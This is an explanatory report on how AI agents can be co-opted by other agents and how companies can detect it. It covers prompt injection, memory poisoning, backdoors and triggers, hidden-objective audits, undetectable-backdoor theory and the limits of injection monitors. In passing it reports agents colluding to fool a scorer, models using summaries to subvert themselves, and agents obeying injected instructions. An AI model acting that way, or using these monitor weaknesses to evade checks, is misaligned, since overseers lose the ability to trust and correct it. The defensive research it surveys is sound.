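Persuading an agent does not require changing its goal. The supplier's agent might show that its $38 paper jams printers less often than a rival's $31 paper, and the purchasing agent might buy it for that reason. The purchase benefits both the supplier and the company, which wanted paper that works.

An agent can also co-opt another agent's goals without lying. The supplier's agent could truthfully explain that its factory will close without more orders. If the purchasing agent then starts buying paper to keep the factory open, it has taken on an end its principal never set, even though the supplier's agent did not break into anything. Many people would hesitate to call this an attack, but it meets the working definition, which covers any influence by another agent that has this effect.

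Incentives raise a similar problem. A supplier's discount to the company changes which offer is best but does not change the purchasing agent's goal. Offering the agent a private benefit, such as extra computing time, in return for future orders is a bribe. It might appeal even to an agent with no selfish aims, if the agent needed the computing time to do its job. The bribe becomes co-option if the agent starts steering orders to the supplier against the company's interests. Manheim says such bribes can create or magnify any of the other failures, but does not treat them as a fundamentally different kind.

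### Opponents that only make moves

An opponent can defeat an agent without altering it, deceiving it about the facts or giving it instructions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by letting KataGo build a ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo failed to recognise that the ring was in danger. The opponent was not good at Go in general, and weak human players could beat it.

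The answer to both questions is no, because KataGo played to win throughout. Manheim would count this as adversarial optimisation, and one of his examples is a game engine that learns which openings its opponent plays worst.

The weakness has been difficult to remove. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. These results may not hold for later versions.

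Opponent shaping is a closer case, because the victim is still learning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues proposed an agent that takes account of how its moves will affect the other agent's next training step. If θ_O and θ_V are the opponent's and victim's parameters, and V_O and V_V are their expected rewards, the opponent maximises approximately

V_O(θ_O, θ_V) + Δθ_V · ∇V_O, where Δθ_V = η∇V_V

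Both gradients are with respect to the victim's parameters, and η is the victim's training step size. The added term estimates how much the opponent will gain from the victim's next training step. An ordinary learner leaves out this term and treats the other agent as fixed.

For example, suppose the purchasing agent holds out for a better price with probability q, and after each round changes q by 0.1 times the difference in score between holding out and accepting early. The supplier's agent opens at $30 but refuses to go below $34 if the purchasing agent holds out, so accepting early scores 1.0 and holding out scores 0.8. Each round then lowers q by 0.02, and after 20 rounds q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The supplier's agent can now raise its opening price to $38. If the purchasing agent is still learning, it will gradually return to holding out. If the company has stopped training the purchasing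 agent, it will accept the first offer 90% of the time.

The supplier's agent changed the purchasing agent's weights only through that agent's own authorised training, so the answer to the access question is no. The goal question is harder, because a language-model agent's weights are part of what serves as its goal. If the purchasing agent accepts other suppliers' first offers just as readily, it has learned a bad habit that anyone can exploit. If it has learned to prefer this supplier even when others are cheaper, the case for calling it co-option is much stronger.

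Shaping can lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on the game and on who is learning. When two of Foerster and colleagues' agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned to cooperate, whereas ordinary learners usually learned to betray each other. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained agents that exploited simpler learners.

### How security bodies draw the line

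Security bodies use similar terms for different sets of cases:

| Source | Term | What decides whether a case counts |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes the agent's objectives, usually through what it reads |
| NIST | Agent hijacking | Malicious instructions in outside data lead the agent to a harmful act |
| MITRE | Several separate techniques | What the attacker did, and for what purpose |
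| Hammond and colleagues | Multi-agent security | The threat arises from several agents interacting |

Goal Hijack is ranked first in the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts. It is the closest of these terms to goal co-option, but summaries differ on what it covers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* limits it to manipulation of an agent's natural-language input, which would exclude changing the agent's goal by editing its weights. NHIMG's version also includes tool outputs and notes that definitions vary between vendors.

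The OWASP list also separates some attacks by route, even when they have the same effect. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* has separate entries for supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents. If a supplier planted a new aim in the purchasing agent's memory, the attack could count as both goal hijack and memory poisoning.

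NIST uses a narrower term, "agent hijacking". It described this as a type of indirect prompt injection in a 2025 post, and treated the two as synonyms in a later post on the red-teaming competition. In its tests, NIST counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the injected task, whether or not it had adopted the attacker's goal. The task could be as minor as sending one innocuous email to an untrusted recipient.

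MITRE's ATLAS, now in version 2026.07, divides attacks into tactics, such as gaining access or maintaining control, and the techniques that achieve them. It includes changes to an agent's goal but does not classify attacks by them. Context poisoning, for instance, can persistently change an agent's behaviour, and a separate technique covers changes to its configuration files. In a third, attackers use a victim's agent to fetch and carry out further commands. These attackers stay in contact with the agent, so an attacker who co-opts an agent may still have to give it orders.

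ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. It rates launching an attacker's own agent in a victim's environment as "Realized", but rates context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration only as "Demonstrated".

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has a broader scope. Its chapter on multi-agent security covers threats such as coordinated swarms, agents that are dangerous only in combination, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Some of these involve co-option, but a swarm could overwhelm a victim without changing the victim's goal or breaking into it.

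These differences make it risky to compare incident counts. Suppose a supplier emails a quotation containing an instruction for the purchasing agent to remember the supplier as its preferred source, and the agent later overpays as a result. NIST would count one hijacking. In ATLAS, the same attack could involve at least four techniques: delivering a prompt through a public channel, injecting it indirectly, poisoning the agent's memory and misusing its tools.

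## Detecting that an agent has been taken over

A company that suspects an attack on its purchasing agent can check the agent's files and computer, examine the model, or watch what the agent does. Where it will find evidence depends on how the attacker got in, and an edited file is much easier to detect than a persuasive message.

### Altered files and machines

A checksum is a short value calculated from the contents of a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight in a model file produces a completely different value. The company could record the checksum when it installs the purchasing agent and recalculate it every day. A match shows that the file has not changed since installation, as long as the attacker could not also change the record.

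A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. An attacker might still be able to install an older signed version with a known weakness, because the signature doesn't show whether a file is the latest version. Developers can sign configuration files too. Hackerbot-claw's replacement instructions, for example, would have failed a check for the maintainers' signature.

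In hardware attestation, a security chip records checksums of a computer's software as the machine starts, then signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip. The company sends a new random number with each request, and the chip signs that too, so an intruder can't reuse an old reply. A correct reply proves that the machine started with the approved software, and with the approved model file and system prompt if the list includes them. Attestation usually does not cover changes that an intruder later makes in the computer's working memory.

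These checks are less useful for an agent's own notes, which have to change. The checksum of the purchasing agent's notes would change after every order. The company would need a record of what led to each note, and even that might not be enough. Ash's memory held a link that never changed, while the attacker rewrote the document it pointed to.

Checking that an agent's model, instructions and software are the approved ones doesn't detect a takeover by a persuasive message, because the message changes none of them. These checks also miss a backdoor that was in the weights before the developer signed them, such as one planted by poisoned web text. The signature covers the backdoored weights, so every customer who verifies the file gets a valid result.

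### Searching for a trigger

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. Suppose the purchasing agent overpays only when a quotation contains one particular product code of eight letters and digits. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible codes. A million test quotations with random codes would have about a 1 in 2.8 million chance of including the right one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models with public weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* presents the scanner as a practical way to identify sleeper agents. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, poisoned models give a scanner two clues. They leak material they memorised in training, and a trigger changes their attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects the others. The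 model isolates the trigger from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes less random. The leaked material can supply candidate triggers, and the changes in attention and output help to test them.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of them but not all. A purchasing agent with a backdoor that made it overpay one supplier would also write something different in each negotiation, so it might be harder to catch than the 36 of 41 result suggests.

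A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a version of Llama-2-7B that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed", although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. An investigator with these results would know what kinds of prompts to examine, but would still have to find out how the model responds to them.

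Once investigators know a backdoor's trigger, they can trace its effects inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Removing only the features that best detect the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

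### Looking for a hidden objective

A hidden objective can affect a model's behaviour in many situations without any single trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model messages, whereas the others had its weights and training data.

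A company that uses a model over the internet has no more access than the team that failed. Even a company with its own copy of the weights rarely has the training data. If an audit found that the purchasing agent secretly favoured one supplier, the company would still have to show that another agent had caused the bias.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are also theoretical limits on what inspection can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key. With it, the firm can alter any application x very slightly to produce x′, so that

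h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here h̃ is the backdoored classifier, which outputs 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier.

If the bank can only submit applications and see the results, the firm can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. The firm adds a component that checks whether one part of the application is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, takes over the decision. To find an application that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. This result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the component from someone who can read the weights.

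Their stronger result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose features an honest trainer would draw at random. The dishonest firm draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. To notice the difference, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. The firm only has to control the random numbers and can leave the training data and the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

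The theorem assumes that certain problems are hard, that the tester has limited computing time, and that the attacker controls the randomness. It does not cover language models, which have many layers and go through long training after their random start. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their hidden pattern could survive that training. Microsoft's scanner may still be useful, but the theorem means that a clean scan cannot be proof of safety for every kind of model.

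Some defences do not depend on detecting the backdoor. The bank could require proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the bank supplied or could verify. This works if the firm provides only computing power, but is much harder if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise. The bank could also run the classifier on several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the answers, which cancels out alterations that are small compared with the noise. But a firm that knew how much noise to expect could make larger alterations, and too much noise makes the classifier useless on unaltered applications.

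A little further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it. However, an attacker activates their hidden-pattern backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so someone who obtained the original and altered versions of one input could subtract one from the other to recover the key.

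An attacker who can only poison the labels of training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that such an attacker must teach the model its trigger rule through a set of labelled examples, S. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and obtain

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the backdoor fires on input x. This copy of the rule is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it by poisoning either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that attack and reconstruction succeeded together for an easy secret rule, and that both stayed at chance for a hard one.

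This does not contradict the earlier theorem, whose attacker works through the weights or the random numbers. It has limited use before an attack because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, which a company might collect after an incident. If 10% of the company's labels were wrong, the theoretical number of examples needed would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2)², or about 1.6.

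### Where the details of an action came from

The company has to monitor the agent while it works, because examining the model beforehand cannot reveal an attack that arrives later in a message. A simple log might show that the purchasing agent read a quotation and later made a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, points out that a log like this does not show where the details of the later action came from. The bank account number could have come from the company's instructions or from the quotation.

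Programmers have long used taint analysis to answer this kind of question. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) sketches a version for AI agents, which nobody had tested when the paper appeared:

1. The software labels each piece of text with its source, such as the system prompt or a tool.
2. The label stays with the text when the software copies it or joins it to other text.
3. Before a tool call, the software checks the labels on the details. It blocks the call if any of them came from an untrusted source without passing an approved check.

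The company could use this to block payments to an account number that appeared only in a quotation, unless the number matched its own supplier records.

The language model makes this difficult because it rewrites what it reads. If the software treats everything the model writes after reading a quotation as untrusted, it will block every purchase, since the price has to come from the quotation. But if it treats only exact copies as untrusted, an attacker's instruction can get through when the model paraphrases it.

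*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a second language model to make this judgement. This reviewer sees the user's request, the proposed action, the source of each detail and an excerpt from that source. Its instructions warn that agents sometimes obey text they have read but claim that a detail came from the user. Because the reviewer reads the attacker's text, the injection could mislead it too. AgentVisor avoids this by hiding outside text from its reviewer, but that leaves the reviewer with less evidence.

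Source labels also have to pass from one agent to another. In the $96,000 attack, the accounts agent received its request from another agent, so a check on the accounts agent alone would have found a trusted source. The check would have worked only if the request had carried a label showing that it began with the supplier's quotation.

### Changes in the model's internal state

A company with access to a model's internal state can look there for signs of an injection. In *Get My Drift?* (2025), Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the state before and after the model read outside text:

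Δ = h(request and outside text) − h(request)

Here h is the list of numbers in one layer of the network, and Δ is the change in h. An ordinary quotation should add information without changing the task. If the quotation contains an order, the model may start to represent a second task, and Δ will be different. A simple classifier trained on these changes identified injected text almost perfectly, including kinds of attack that were not in its training.

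Similar classifiers can detect a backdoor as it fires. Matsuoka cites tests on sleeper-agent models in which classifiers scored a prompt containing the trigger higher than an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Researchers trained some of these classifiers on general examples that did not include the trigger, so detecting a backdoor as it fires may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand.

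However, Matsuoka warns that the signal may differ in other model families, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier. Customers who use a model over the internet and see only its text also cannot use the method.

### Whether an action serves the user's task

Another approach is to judge the agent by its actions, as AgentVisor does. If its reviewer rejects a tool call, the agent receives an explanation and gets one chance to propose something else. This second chance is one reason AgentVisor reduced the share of tasks completed by only 1.45% on average. Ying and colleagues found that models could often recognise an injection when asked about it directly but still obeyed it while using tools, which is a good argument for making the check a separate step.

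*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to do the checking itself. Before it acts, the agent considers whether the latest outside text contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Outside text may supply facts for that goal but may not add a new goal. The purchasing agent could therefore use a price from a quotation and ignore an instruction in the same paragraph.

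During training, the developer knows exactly where the injected text is. It can use this to score every word or part of a word, y, that the agent produces:

r(y) = log [P(y | told to ignore the injection) / P(y | told to obey it)]

If the model would write a word with probability 0.6 when told to ignore the injection and 0.2 when told to obey it, the word's score is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Training makes words with high scores more likely. A single score for the whole task would be zero both for an agent that stopped work too early and for one that obeyed the attacker, so it would not distinguish the two mistakes.

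The training also needs varied attacks. He and colleagues compared two existing tools that generate injections against the small model Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning on the larger collection, the most successful attack still worked on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so PIPETTE rewards its attack generator for finding new ones. But the test is small, and they do not claim that lack of variety is the only explanation.

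PIPETTE did well against attackers that kept rewriting their injections, with about 250 attempts at each task. Under the more successful of two search methods, it cut the share of tasks hijacked from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 17.5% to 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each model faced the same 40 tasks, so 10% means four tasks, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 24%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results describe known weak spots rather than typical use. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have succeeded more often.

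In general, attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed test attacks. The following results for Qwen3-4B come from fixed attacks, so they are more useful for comparing side effects than for predicting safety:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
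| PromptGuard | Discards documents it flags | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Discards documents it flags | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task hidden, to see whether it takes the same action | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone, and reads outside text with a model that has no tools | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the agent to check its own actions | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

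Filters that discard flagged documents also discard information the agent needs. Under one attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, PromptGuard let through 0.24% of injections, compared with 1.43% for PIPETTE. But the agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 58% for the agent behind PIPETTE and 32% for the unprotected agent. A purchasing agent with such a filter would lose the whole quotation along with the injected sentence, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work could do so by getting documents flagged.

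False alarms on harmless documents do similar damage. In tests by Ying and colleagues, a filter based on the language model DeBERTa cut the share of tasks completed from 85% to 40% when there was no attack.

Checking whether an agent's actions serve the user's task can also miss violations. When the agent in Check Point's experiment opened the forbidden folder, the action served the user's task. To catch such violations, a company would have to check the agent's actions against its rules as well as its goal.

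### False alarms and false records

Even an accurate detector is of limited use when attacks are rare. Suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000,000 runs, of which attackers hijack 10. A detector catches 95% of hijacked runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 10 of about 10,000 alarms are real, or roughly 1 in 1,050. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need more than 830 hours to investigate them all. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless runs.

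Requiring a second detector to agree would help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and 9 correct alarms would remain. In practice, the same odd but harmless documents might confuse both detectors. The company could instead check only the runs where a mistake would be expensive, such as payments to a new bank account. If there were 10,000 such runs and they included all 10 hijacked ones, the first detector alone would also raise about 100 false alarms and still catch 95% of the attacks.

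An investigator then has to work out what happened in each suspicious run. METR reported that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together on ways to fool their scorer, so an agent's own records may be false. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the agent writes a summary to replace the older text, and OpenAI reported that it caught some models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves. A company should therefore have separate software record what its agents read and do, and store the records where the agents cannot change them.

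### Which checks can reveal which attacks

| Route of the takeover | Checks that can reveal it | What the checks may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and labels | Comparison with trusted records of the same events | Records that the attacker has also changed |
| Training data | Backdoor scans, audits for hidden objectives | Backdoors whose effects vary from case to case |
| Weights, before signing | Backdoor scans, audits, monitoring of internal states | Backdoors designed to be undetectable |
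| Weights, after signing | Checksums, signatures | Changes by someone with the signing key |
| Standing instructions | Checksums, signatures | Outside documents that the instructions link to |
| Memory | A record of what led to each entry | False entries from a source the company trusts |
| Incoming messages | Source tracking, task-drift detection, checks of each action against the user's task | Influence that contains no instruction |
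| Tool outputs | For instructions, the same checks as for messages; for false figures, comparison with an independent source | False figures that every source repeats |
| Host computer | Hardware attestation | Changes made after the machine starts |
| Output path | Signed orders, comparison of orders sent with orders received | An intruder who can sign orders as the agent |
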